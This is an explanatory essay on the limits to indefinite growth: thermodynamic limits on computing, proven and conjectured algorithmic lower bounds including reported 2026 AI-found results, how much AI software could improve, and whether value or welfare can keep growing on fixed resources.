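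In practice, the gain would be smaller. Below about 10^−8 kelvin, which space will reach in roughly 270 billion years, quantum effects cause most errors, and further cooling doesn't reduce these errors. Cold computers also shed heat extremely slowly. If a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies ran near the lowest temperature, the heat from a single erasure would force it to pause for 100 quadrillion years.

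Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the argument for waiting. They say that the scarce resource is negentropy, not energy, as Sandberg and colleagues had assumed. Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have. A blank memory tape is a simple example. A computer can swap each unwanted bit for a blank one until the tape is full, whatever the temperature of space.

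The same holds for a hot tank of gas next to a cold one. An engine running on the temperature difference can power the erasures and put the unwanted entropy into the colder tank until both tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase equals the tanks' initial negentropy in bits. Today's universe is full of such differences, and a civilization can use them at any time without loss. It would waste future opportunities only if it let the entropy escape into the background radiation while the radiation was still warm.

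Waiting would start to help once a civilization controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it all to the same temperature. The only temperature difference left would be between this matter and the cooling sky. If the civilization exploited that difference as fast as it appeared, it would gain almost nothing. If it waited until the sky was as cold as possible, the number of bits it could erase would be inversely proportional to the final temperature, as Sandberg and colleagues claim. Even then, it could keep computing for a while by walling off some of the background radiation and using it as another tank.

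The rebuttal is convincing about the present, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarized the original argument fairly. It removes the main physical reason for a superintelligent civilization to postpone its thinking. It leaves open the possibility of a large bonus at the very end, though Bennett and colleagues say that a more realistic model of the cosmos might eliminate that too. Hanson adds in Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that a computer uses less negentropy per operation if it runs more slowly. A civilization that wanted to make its resources last would thus start at once and run slowly. Much of its thinking might then still happen very late, as a result of this slow pace rather than a delayed start.

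Either way, the total is finite. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that in a universe that kept getting colder, a civilization could think forever on a limited store of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, conclude that this fails if the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as it seems to be doing. The temperature then has a floor above absolute zero, so correcting an error always uses at least a minimum amount of energy, and a finite store must run out.

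### If present physics is wrong

All these limits rest on current theories, and scientists have had to replace successful theories before. Sandberg and Manheim admit that they cannot refute this objection, but they give two reasons to doubt that new physics will make endless growth possible. First, new theories usually refine old ones and keep what they got right. Einstein's theory of gravity corrected Newton's, for example, but it still predicts that objects fall. Second, new physics has tended to add restrictions. Relativity set a speed limit that Newton's laws did not include, and quantum mechanics limits what anyone can measure or control.

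Some supposed limits have turned out not to be limits, which weakens the second reason. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release a minimum amount of heat, but Landauer and Bennett later showed that this was wrong. Nuclear physics revealed a source of energy millions of times as concentrated as coal. Some of the numbers in this section may not be permanent either, and finding a way around one of these limits would itself be a technological advance.

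The size of the reachable universe is among the less certain limits because it depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. Ord warns that the standard account is not settled and that some evidence counts against it. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard theory *w* is −1, and Sandberg and Manheim cite a measurement of −0.98 ± 0.06. Heyl, in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, finds that if *w* were −1/3 or higher, there would be no limit to how far a traveller could eventually go.

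That discovery would matter a great deal over billions of years, but it wouldn't bring back exponential growth. A civilization in such a universe could keep acquiring matter forever, but its total would grow no faster than the cube of time. To sustain even 1 percent growth in resources, it would have to travel faster than light or create usable energy out of nothing. According to relativity, faster-than-light travel would also make it possible to send messages into the past, so a theory that permitted it would have to change much more of physics than the speed limit.

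## How much more algorithms can do with the same hardware

Physics limits how many operations a computer can carry out. How much those operations achieve depends on the algorithm, the step-by-step method the computer follows. A better algorithm gets the same result with less computation.

The gain from a better algorithm usually depends on the size of the problem. For example, a simple way to sort a list is to find the smallest item, move it to the front, and repeat this with the rest, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* items. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their first items. The last column of the table shows how long hardware that doubles in speed every two years would take to provide the same gain.

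| Items | Comparisons, simple method | Comparisons, merge sort (at most) | Gain | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 573 | 9-fold | 6 years |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 19 million | 26,000-fold | 29 years |
| 1 billion | 5×10^17 | 29 billion | 17 million-fold | 48 years |

Few problems have seen improvements this large. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the history of 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. About half had improved little or not at all, and 14 percent had improved enough to transform how people could use them. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 percent of the families had gained at least about as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

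### Floors that mathematicians have proved

In the worst case, merge sort already makes close to the fewest comparisons possible. A list of *n* different items has *n*! possible orders, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orders. Any method that always sorts correctly by comparing items must therefore make at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, or roughly *n* log₂ *n* − 1.44*n*. For a million items, that minimum is 18.49 million comparisons, and merge sort never makes more than 18.95 million. A superintelligent AI could reduce the worst case by at most 2.4 percent. Any further gain would be a constant factor, for example from making each comparison faster.

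But this minimum applies only to methods that compare items with each other. A program can sort nine-digit numbers by putting them into ten piles by their last digit, gathering the piles in order, and repeating this for each digit to the left. Sorting a million numbers this way takes nine million placements and no comparisons.

Some problems also have a proven minimum number of steps on a quantum computer. Finding one entry in an unsorted list of *N* takes an ordinary computer about *N*/2 steps on average. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that takes about (π/4)√*N*, and other researchers proved that no quantum algorithm can do better. For a trillion entries, this means about 785,000 steps instead of 500 billion. If the list is in alphabetical order, however, an ordinary computer needs only 40 steps, because each step can rule out half of the remaining entries.

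In November 2026 OpenAI proved a limit on how fast matrices can be multiplied, the operation that makes up most of the work of training neural networks. The school method multiplies two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in about *n*³ steps. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.371, and many hoped to reach 2, but OpenAI showed that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. According to the Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any method that uses ordinary arithmetic needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For tables with 10,000 rows, the minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the school method. The theorem does not make existing programs faster.

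Algorithms for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, have also moved closer to their limit. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI cut the number of steps from about *n* log *n*, the standard for 60 years, to about *n*√(log *n*), and proved that methods in one broad class need at least about that many. For a signal with a million samples, the new method would take about 4.5 times fewer steps if the constant factors were the same.

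### Floors that researchers only conjectured

For most hard problems, nobody has proved that a solution requires anywhere near as much computation as the best known method uses. Researchers have instead conjectured how much is required, and several of the best-known conjectures turned out to be false in October 2026.

The most famous concerned 3-SAT. The problem has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with at most three variables. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* steps, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Better methods had already reduced this to about 1.307^*n*, or 4×10^11 for 100 variables, the record given in August 2026 by *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems.

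The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, would limit such gains. It holds that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps. If so, researchers might keep lowering the base from 1.307, but they could never get it arbitrarily close to 1.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

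2^(*C* *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

where *C* is a constant. The exponent still rises with *n*, but the exponent per variable falls towards zero, which ETH had ruled out. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, within hours.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of the method with a tiny example. Suppose the conditions are "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight possible settings satisfy both. Because the conditions share B, a computer cannot count the solutions to each separately and multiply. So the method replaces B in the second condition with a blend, (1 − *T*)B + *T*C:

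- At *T* = 0, the blend is just B, and the problem is the original one.
- At *T* = 1, the second condition becomes "C or C", and the problem splits in two. The first part has three solutions and the second has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3.
- Between these points, the count follows the straight line 5 − 2*T*. Knowing its height (3) and slope (−2) at *T* = 1 is enough to work back to the answer at *T* = 0, which is 5.

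The full algorithm combines many variables at once, so the line becomes a complicated curve. Much of the work goes into calculating slopes, because the problem splits cleanly only at the chosen points.

This is of little practical use for solving actual formulas. OpenAI did not state the constant *C*, so Dias and Lima tried several values. If *C* is 2, the algorithm is faster than trying every setting only for formulas with more than 10^32 variables. If *C* is 3, the threshold rises to 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable. That proof guarantees a gain only when the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits, and nobody could ever write down a formula that long. A later algorithm might have much better constants, but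 they would have to improve enormously for it to be useful in practice.

Two other conjectured floors were disproved in the same month. One was for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the other was for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's Claude, that lowers the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for shortest routes from 3 to 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM improvement would halve the number of steps only once the list reached about 10^376 numbers. Mathematicians had proved the old floors for restricted kinds of method, and the new algorithm avoids those restrictions by using matrix multiplication, much as sorting by digits avoids the floor for sorting by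 comparisons.

Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes notes he wrote two years earlier on why people believed these conjectures. They did so mainly because many researchers had looked for faster algorithms and failed. Such failures are evidently weak evidence that no better algorithm exists. Gasarch now suggests 1.5 as a new lower bound for the 3SUM exponent, though he jokes that AI will beat it. So far, however, the conjectures have been wrong by too little to matter for inputs of any practical size.

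### What remains open

None of this settles whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P equaled NP, every problem with easily checked solutions would also have a reasonably fast method for finding them. 3-SAT is in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class.

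The new algorithm is far from polynomial, and its gains do not carry over to NP as a whole. Computational Complexity gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of *n* places. Solving it still takes about 2^*n* steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds enough variables to wipe out the gain.

Most of the lower bounds derived from ETH also still hold in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. In its 3-SAT form, the hypothesis rules out any algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps, where *c* is a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithm is consistent with this. But the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also a conjecture and could turn out to be false.

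A question closely related to P versus NP is whether the permanent can be calculated in a polynomial number of steps using only additions and multiplications. The permanent is the same sum of products as the determinant from school algebra, but with all its signs positive. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes Anthropic's proof that the permanent cannot be calculated in this way. So AI has been ruling out some ways to compute faster as well as finding others.

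### Linear programming

A linear program finds the best value of some quantity, such as a factory's profit, subject to limits on labour, materials and so on, where every relationship is a weighted sum. Companies use it to plan production and schedule flights. Polynomial-time algorithms for it have existed since Leonid Khachiyan's work in the 1970s. But as the researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the number of arithmetic steps they take could grow with the number of digits in the data. Replacing every price with a thousand-digit number might require more steps as well as longer ones.

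A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this because its number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) described the existence of such an algorithm as an open question in October 2026. OpenAI released one on 24 November, the mathematician Gil Kalai reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). The new algorithm provides a stronger guarantee but isn't necessarily faster. Most software stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, so few users have the problem it solves.

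On the same day, OpenAI released a negative result about the simplex method, a popular way of solving linear programs. The possible solutions form a many-sided shape, and the textbook version of the method moves along its edges from corner to corner. OpenAI proved that on some shapes even the shortest route takes more than a polynomial number of steps. Huiberts thinks the practical relevance is limited. The smallest such shape in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and software used in practice doesn't stick to the edges. It alters the constraints slightly, and she and her colleagues had already shown that a simplex method that does this runs in polynomial time.

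### Why practice and theory diverge

Each of these bounds describes the worst case, and the problems that people want to solve are often much easier. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that other researchers then proved that no shorter tour exists, using the equivalent of 85 years on one processor. A method that took 2^*n* steps for *n* places would have needed about 10^7,519 steps.

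Programs for 3-SAT have a similar advantage. The best ones use conflict-driven clause learning, which turns each dead end into a new condition that keeps the program from repeating it. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat clause learning. There is a precedent in graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. László Babai made a celebrated theoretical advance on it in 2015, but according to *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), he predicted that his methods could never match the programs already in use.

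Ryan Williams, who had doubted ETH for years, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that its refutation opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing in many areas. Impagliazzo expects almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences. Both could be right, since ideas from an impractical algorithm sometimes lead to a practical one. But the evidence so far doesn't justify much increase in estimates of what fixed hardware can do.

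### How much better AI software could become

Training an AI model has no known floor like the one for sorting, so any estimate of the remaining room has to start from a comparison. Davidson and colleagues compare AI with the human brain and conclude that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. Together with their 20 for hardware, this makes 33. The software estimate has three steps:

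1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations.
2. Training GPT-6 would take about 10^29, if the jump from GPT-4 matched the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of its operations were as useful as one in a brain, the brain would be about 5 orders of magnitude more efficient at learning.
3. The brain is not the limit either. Better data and better learning algorithms could add another 4 to 12 orders.

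The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The figure in step 1 corresponds to a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for about 30 years. That rate is very uncertain. In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, Joseph Carlsmith considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. That alone could move the result by two orders of magnitude in either direction, which would widen the range to between 7 and 19.

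Step 2 is a forecast from February 2025, and it compares unlike things. A large model learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law and medicine, so some of its extra computation goes toward breadth that no person has. If a model trained with 10^27 operations could learn as much as a person, the gap would be 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5. The 10^24 figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth. However, the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, and engineers would need to discover an equally good starting point only once.

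Most of the uncertainty comes from step 3. Davidson and colleagues mention that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that evolution searches blindly, and that brains must satisfy biological constraints. Their range of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude comes from a separate paper, forthcoming at the time. Roughly, a person who spends 15,000 hours in class by the age of 30 has been awake for about 175,000 hours, so cutting out everything else would save about one order of magnitude. The remaining 3 to 11 would have to come from better teaching material and better algorithms.

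The upper end is hard to believe. An improvement of 17 orders of magnitude would cut training that now takes 10^29 operations to 10^12, which a chip performing 10^15 operations a second could finish in a thousandth of a second. With 9 orders of magnitude, the same chip would need a little over a day. Training compute also has a rough floor. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult remembers about a billion bits. Writing down that much information takes roughly 10^9 operations, so better algorithms cannot reduce the 10^29 by much more than 20 orders of magnitude, and the possible reduction is smaller for a model that stores more information than a person.

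Genewein and colleagues use a single figure for algorithmic progress, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, but the gain depends on the size of the model being trained. An earlier study estimated that AI training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested the main innovations of that period on small models and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Other innovations in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10.

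Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of increasing size and found that much of the missing gain appears only at large scale. Most of it came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with computation, as merge sort's does with the length of the list. By extrapolating to the largest models, they could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain. A laboratory that kept its hardware fixed at a small scale would have seen far less progress than is usually estimated. Likewise, an estimate of 13 orders of magnitude has no definite meaning until one specifies the task and the scale.

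### Whether new tasks lift the bound

Algorithmic gains are bounded for any fixed task on a fixed input, because a computation takes at least one step. If a task takes 10^29 operations today, better algorithms can reduce that number by at most 29 orders of magnitude, and by less if the answer is long. But some artificial problems whose inputs can grow without limit have no best algorithm. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for every method of solving such a problem, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. Even then, the improvements on any particular input must run out.

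People can often escape a bound by changing the task. By June 2003 the researchers working on the Swedish tour had shown that no route could be shorter than Helsgaun's by more than 69 units out of 855,597, or less than a hundredth of one percent. They did not prove that his was the shortest until May 2004. The first result would have been enough for a delivery company. Entirely new tasks leave more room for improvement, because the first method for solving a problem is rarely close to the best one.

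A computer with fixed hardware could not improve forever, even with an endless supply of new tasks. With *M* bits of memory, it can hold at most 2^*M* different programs, so the number it could try is finite. For one gigabyte, that number has 2.4 billion digits, so a civilization with constant hardware would never try them all. Its progress would end long before that limit if it ran out of programs worth finding.

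## Whether value can keep growing when matter and energy cannot

Value could keep growing after resources and computation stop growing if people could keep getting more out of the same matter and energy. Caplan wrote on the blog Econlib (2009) that he was baffled by Hanson's claim that growth must end. He expected working virtual reality within a century, and asked why an economy couldn't then grow by 1 percent or even 10 percent a year forever inside simulations. He argued that everyone could rule a simulated utopia, even though they couldn't all be emperor of an infinite universe. The simulation wouldn't need to be accurate at microscopic scales, he added, because hardly anyone would care.

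Several of Caplan's readers answered that simulations run on computers, which are made of atoms. A civilization with a fixed amount of computation would eventually have to choose between running more minds and giving the existing ones a richer world. For growth to continue forever, the value of each simulation would have to rise without limit.

### Hanson's gamble

In *Limits To Growth*, Hanson uses an imaginary bet to test whether anyone's living standard could rise by the factor of 10^140 that his arithmetic requires. A person at subsistence level can choose a guaranteed rise to today's average living standard, which Hanson puts at 20 times subsistence, or roll 69 ten-sided dice. If every die comes up 1, the person's living standard rises to 10^140 times subsistence, and otherwise it stays at subsistence.

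Economists compare such options by their utility, a number that expresses how strongly someone prefers an outcome. Hanson first supposes that utility is the square root of income, measured in multiples of subsistence:

- The certain improvement has a utility of √20, or about 4.5.
- The gamble has an expected utility of about 10^−69 × √(10^140) + 1, or 11. The 1 is the utility of staying at subsistence.

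This person should therefore take the gamble. Hanson thinks no human would, because no experience is so enjoyable that people would prefer such a tiny chance of it to a large and certain improvement. He allows that someone might design creatures capable of such enjoyment.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that utility grows with the square root of income. The table gives the smallest chance of winning at which someone would prefer the gamble to the certain improvement, for four possible relationships between utility and income.

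| Utility of an income *c* times subsistence | Smallest acceptable chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Square root of *c* | 3 in 10^70 |
| Fourth root of *c* | 1 in 10^35 |
| ln *c* | 1 in 108 |
| 1 − 1/*c* | 95% |

In the last two rows, the bet is no longer absurd. If utility is the logarithm of income, every 1 percent rise in income adds the same amount of utility, so exponential growth in income produces only linear growth in utility. In the last row, utility can never exceed 1, and someone with today's average income already has 95 percent of the maximum. Hanson's bet is a strong argument against exponential growth in utility, but it does not rule out income growing by a factor of 10^140 while utility grows far less.

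In a second Econlib post, Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and one very good virtual reality machine. Inside the machine the person is a god, and whatever he thinks happens. Caplan asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely greater than ours. Hanson replied by asking what the man would give up to play god if he started with a life like ours. Would he give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance to do it? Would he live on half his income for most of his life to play god for an arbitrarily small part of it? If he would refuse once the chance or the time became small enough, playing god has only finite value to him.

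One of Caplan's readers pointed out that endless wishes might add up to a finite amount of utility. Suppose the god fulfils his most valuable wish first. If each wish is worth half as much as the one before, all of them together are worth at most twice the first. If their values fall more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no limit, but a million wishes are worth only about 14 times the first.

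### A perfect year on every atom

Karnofsky asked what would make several world economies per atom possible. His simplest answer is a single experience so good that people would pay 10^85 dollars for it, which is 10^71 times the world's annual output. One buyer would be enough, because a human body contains only about 10^28 atoms. But valuing an experience that highly would roughly mean accepting a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it and otherwise dying at once. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took this gamble, there would be about a 90 percent chance that they would all die. Karnofsky admits that the comparison assumes people are indifferent to risk, which real people are not.

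He then tries to describe the best world he can imagine:

1. The best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world economy produces in a year.
2. In a "perfect year", every second is that good. Karnofsky values such a year at about 3×10^8 world economies.
3. Every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year. With 10^70 atoms, this is worth 3×10^78 world economies.

At 2 percent growth, the economy would reach this level in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years it would be 20 billion times larger, so there would have to be one person per atom, each living a year worth 20 billion times as much as a perfect one.

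A year has about 3×10^7 seconds, a tenth of Karnofsky's figure, but correcting this makes the date only 116 years earlier. The date moves much more if each person needs a body of 10^28 atoms, in which case the galaxy reaches its limit after about 5,800 years.

Step 1 is the weakest part. Karnofsky reasons that one second cannot be worth more than the year's output because that output includes it. But economic output covers mainly what people pay for, and many of the best moments in life are free. The best second any human has had may also be far below the best a redesigned mind could have. Karnofsky thinks growth beyond this point would require re-engineering human experience, which he doesn't rule out. His argument covers only what he calls "really real" growth, in which whatever is valuable about a year's output increases by 2 percent. He leaves aside whether growth in official statistics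 is of this kind.

### From finitely many states to finite value

In a 2009 comment on Hanson's post, Ord questioned how much one could prove from finite physics. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. If each state has a finite value, one of those values must be the highest. But this doesn't establish how high it is, or how fast it rises as the region grows. Ord added that some arrangements of matter might have infinite value.

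To see why the second unknown matters, suppose a mind's welfare rose with the square of its computing power. Merging a million equal minds into one would then multiply their total welfare by a million without using any more matter. But growth still would not be exponential. If a civilization's matter increased with the cube of time, its welfare could rise with at most the sixth power of time, and its growth rate would be 6/*t* instead of 3/*t*. Exponential growth would require welfare to rise faster than any fixed power of a mind's size.

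Sandberg and Manheim try to close these gaps. They assume a single universe that obeys physics as now understood. They also assume that everyone who values anything is a physical being, and they count only value that somebody's decisions can affect. They begin with economic value and ask what return humanity could earn by turning the Milky Way into something valuable over the next 100,000 years. Their starting investment is 50 quadrillion dollars, meant as the present value of all future output at today's level. (Their own inputs give 5 quadrillion, but the difference changes the returns by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.)

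| Use of the galaxy's mass | Total value in dollars | Average annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, at 5.24 dollars a milligram | 1.5×10^49 | 0.075% |
| People who each produce 1 million dollars a year | 4×10^51 | 0.08% |
| People who each produce today's world output | 4×10^59 | 0.1% |
| People who each produce 10^100 dollars a year | 4×10^145 | 0.3% |
| The same people, with only 60,000 years available | 2×10^145 | 0.5% |

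These very different totals give similar returns because returns compound. To earn 2 percent a year for 100,000 years, each of these people would have to produce about 10^831 dollars a year. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that long-run economic growth can be at most polynomial, because accumulated matter grows no faster than the cube of time. But this follows only if the value of a kilogram of matter has a limit, which Caplan denied. The table makes a limit seem likely but doesn't prove that one exists.

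Sandberg and Manheim also make a more general argument based on the number of possible states. They estimate that the space within reach in 100,000 years could hold at most 10^134 bits, so it has at most 2^(10^134) possible states. If value could be as large as the number of states, 2 percent growth could continue for about 3.5×10^135 years. That assumption is implausible, and Sandberg and Manheim doubt that storing a huge number in a computer would create anything worthwhile. Still, the finite number of states alone sets no useful limit on growth.

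Next they define one state as more valuable than another if someone would choose it instead. With finitely many states, the best can therefore be only finitely many steps above the worst. But the number of steps doesn't determine how large they are. Three states could be worth 0, 1 and 10^1000, or the last could be worth infinitely more than the others.

Sandberg and Manheim answer that finite numbers can represent even "infinite" preferences. Imagine someone for whom one human life outweighs any number of bananas, and one banana outweighs any number of blueberries. If the universe can hold at most *M* of each, the following values produce the same choices:

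*U* = blueberries + (*M* + 1) × bananas + (*M* + 1)² × lives

With *M* equal to 10, a banana is worth 11 blueberries and a life 121, while ten bananas and ten blueberries together are worth only 120. The paper values a life at *M*² + 1, or 101, which is too low, but (*M* + 1)² gives the correct 121. Using the separate maximum for each fruit in the Milky Way, the paper finds that a life would need to be worth only about 10^89 blueberries.

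This works for choices between certain outcomes. Gambles are harder to handle, because someone who values a life infinitely more than a blueberry would give up a blueberry for any chance of saving a life. Someone who values a life at 10^89 blueberries would keep the blueberry if the chance were below 1 in 10^89. A reader of Manheim's post *the upper limit of value* also objected that the formula depends on knowing *M*, so anyone who discovered that the universe was larger than expected would have to change their values to keep the same preferences.

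To deal with gambles, Sandberg and Manheim argue that some probabilities are too small to matter. They imagine a man who prefers a 1 in 10^100 chance of 100 billion dollars to one dollar for certain. Even if he won, he could never rationally believe it. Bank statements, newspaper reports and the word of all his friends might amount to odds of 10^50 to 1, far too little to overcome his initial doubt. A finite universe contains limited evidence, so they conclude that a probability is meaningless for decisions if it is so small that no evidence could convince someone the event had happened. This is the least convincing step in their argument, because people care about many outcomes they will never be able to check, such as what happens to their descendants, and it isn't obvious why a probability must be checkable to count.

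Other objections reject the assumptions of *The Upper Limit of Value*. Someone who believes that infinitely many exact copies of them exist, all making the same choice, might regard each choice as having infinite effects. Another reader, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees a more than 0.1 percent chance that physics is wrong in a way that allows infinities, which is enough to make expected value infinite. Manheim replies that anyone who reasons this way must base every decision on that possibility and neglect the very large finite value that almost certainly exists. This consequence is uncomfortable, but it doesn't refute the objection.

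Even if value is finite, "2 percent growth in value" may have no definite meaning. Sandberg and Manheim note that adding 17 to every utility changes nobody's preferences. But it turns a rise from 1 to 2, which is 100 percent growth, into a rise from 18 to 19, which is less than 6 percent. A growth rate for utility therefore requires a zero point, which preferences alone don't determine.

### How new goods raise the ceiling

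Trammell argues in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that lives have improved mainly through new products, which much of the debate so far has overlooked by treating a better life as a larger quantity of something. He imagines a medieval society that consumes only horses. More horses make people better off, but only up to a point, and a middle-class person in a rich country today seems better off than anyone could be with horses alone. Today's living standard is therefore infinitely high when measured in horses.

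Caplan's god might be infinitely better off than us in the sense that no quantity of present-day goods would be an acceptable substitute for his powers. Yet he might still refuse to give up a comfortable life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of having those powers. Hanson's gambles measure the gain in utility, which can be finite even when no amount of present-day goods could match it.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, express the idea with a formula. The utility of consuming a quantity *c* of one good is

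*u*(*c*) = *ū* + (*c* + *c̄*)^(1−θ)/(1 − θ)

where *ū* is the most utility that the good can provide, θ is a number greater than 1 that determines how quickly people tire of it, and *c̄* is a constant chosen so that consuming nothing gives zero utility. Total utility is the sum over all goods. If *ū* is 1 and θ is 2, the formula reduces to *c*/(1 + *c*).

In the economy of food and string quartets, someone with 99 units of food then has a utility of 0.99. Doubling the food adds only 0.005, while a single unit of string quartets adds 0.5, a hundred times as much. Inventing string quartets also raises the highest possible utility from 1 to 2. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, quotes a real example from Trammell and Jones. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died in 1836 of an infection that 10 dollars' worth of antibiotics could probably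 cure today.

According to Trammell's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), standard growth models understate the benefits of growth because they treat new products as equivalent to more of the old ones. A bigger loaf of bread is equivalent to more bread, but only goods that the old ones cannot replace raise the ceiling on welfare per person. If people kept inventing such goods, Trammell thinks welfare per person could in principle rise without limit.

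This is harder than the model suggests. If inventors add the same number of goods every year, the ceiling rises linearly. For it to rise by 2 percent a year, the number of goods would have to grow exponentially, reaching 10^70 times today's number after about 8,100 years. The formula also adds up utilities as if people had unlimited time, but a person who spent one second on each good could try only about 2.5 billion in an 80-year life. Medicine can lengthen life, and machines might speed up thought, but more experience requires more computation. New goods are a good reason to expect welfare to rise long after people have enough of everything that exists now, but a much weaker reason to expect it to rise forever on fixed resources.

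Trammell and Jones also try to measure welfare directly, from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If workers demand an extra 1,000 dollars a year for a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, the "value of a statistical life" is 10 million dollars. Since death costs a person all remaining utility, this method also provides the missing zero point. The growth rate of lifetime utility is

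*g*(utility) = *g*(value of a statistical life) + ρ − *i*

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and *i* is the interest rate. The last two terms correct for the falling utility of an extra dollar. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the three numbers are 6.0, 1 and 4.7 percent, so lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year.

That is roughly a sevenfold rise, and another version gives a fivefold one. Conventional methods, which consider only the quantity of consumption, give about a doubling. But Trammell and Jones warn that if the correct interest rate were 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, their method would show lifetime utility falling by more than half. Their main estimates also show it falling by 0.5 percent a year since 1980, which is hard to reconcile with the new goods of that period. And people may pay more to avoid death for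 reasons other than better lives, such as a declining belief in heaven. The method captures benefits that GDP misses, but its results are too uncertain to show how fast welfare has grown.

### What GDP can and cannot reveal

Real GDP depends on history as well as on what people now have, as Trammell shows with an example of food and string quartets. If string quartets are invented and later disappear, people have the same food as if quartets had never been invented, but real GDP is lower.

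He extends the example to a long list of possible goods. If researchers work on only one good, its output grows by 5 percent a year. If they divide their time among *n* goods, the output of each grows by 5/*n* percent, and so does GDP. Inventing another good then makes people better off but slows GDP growth. GDP would still track prosperity, because richer countries could afford more of everything and later decades would be better than earlier ones, but it would be little help in judging which of two possible futures is better.

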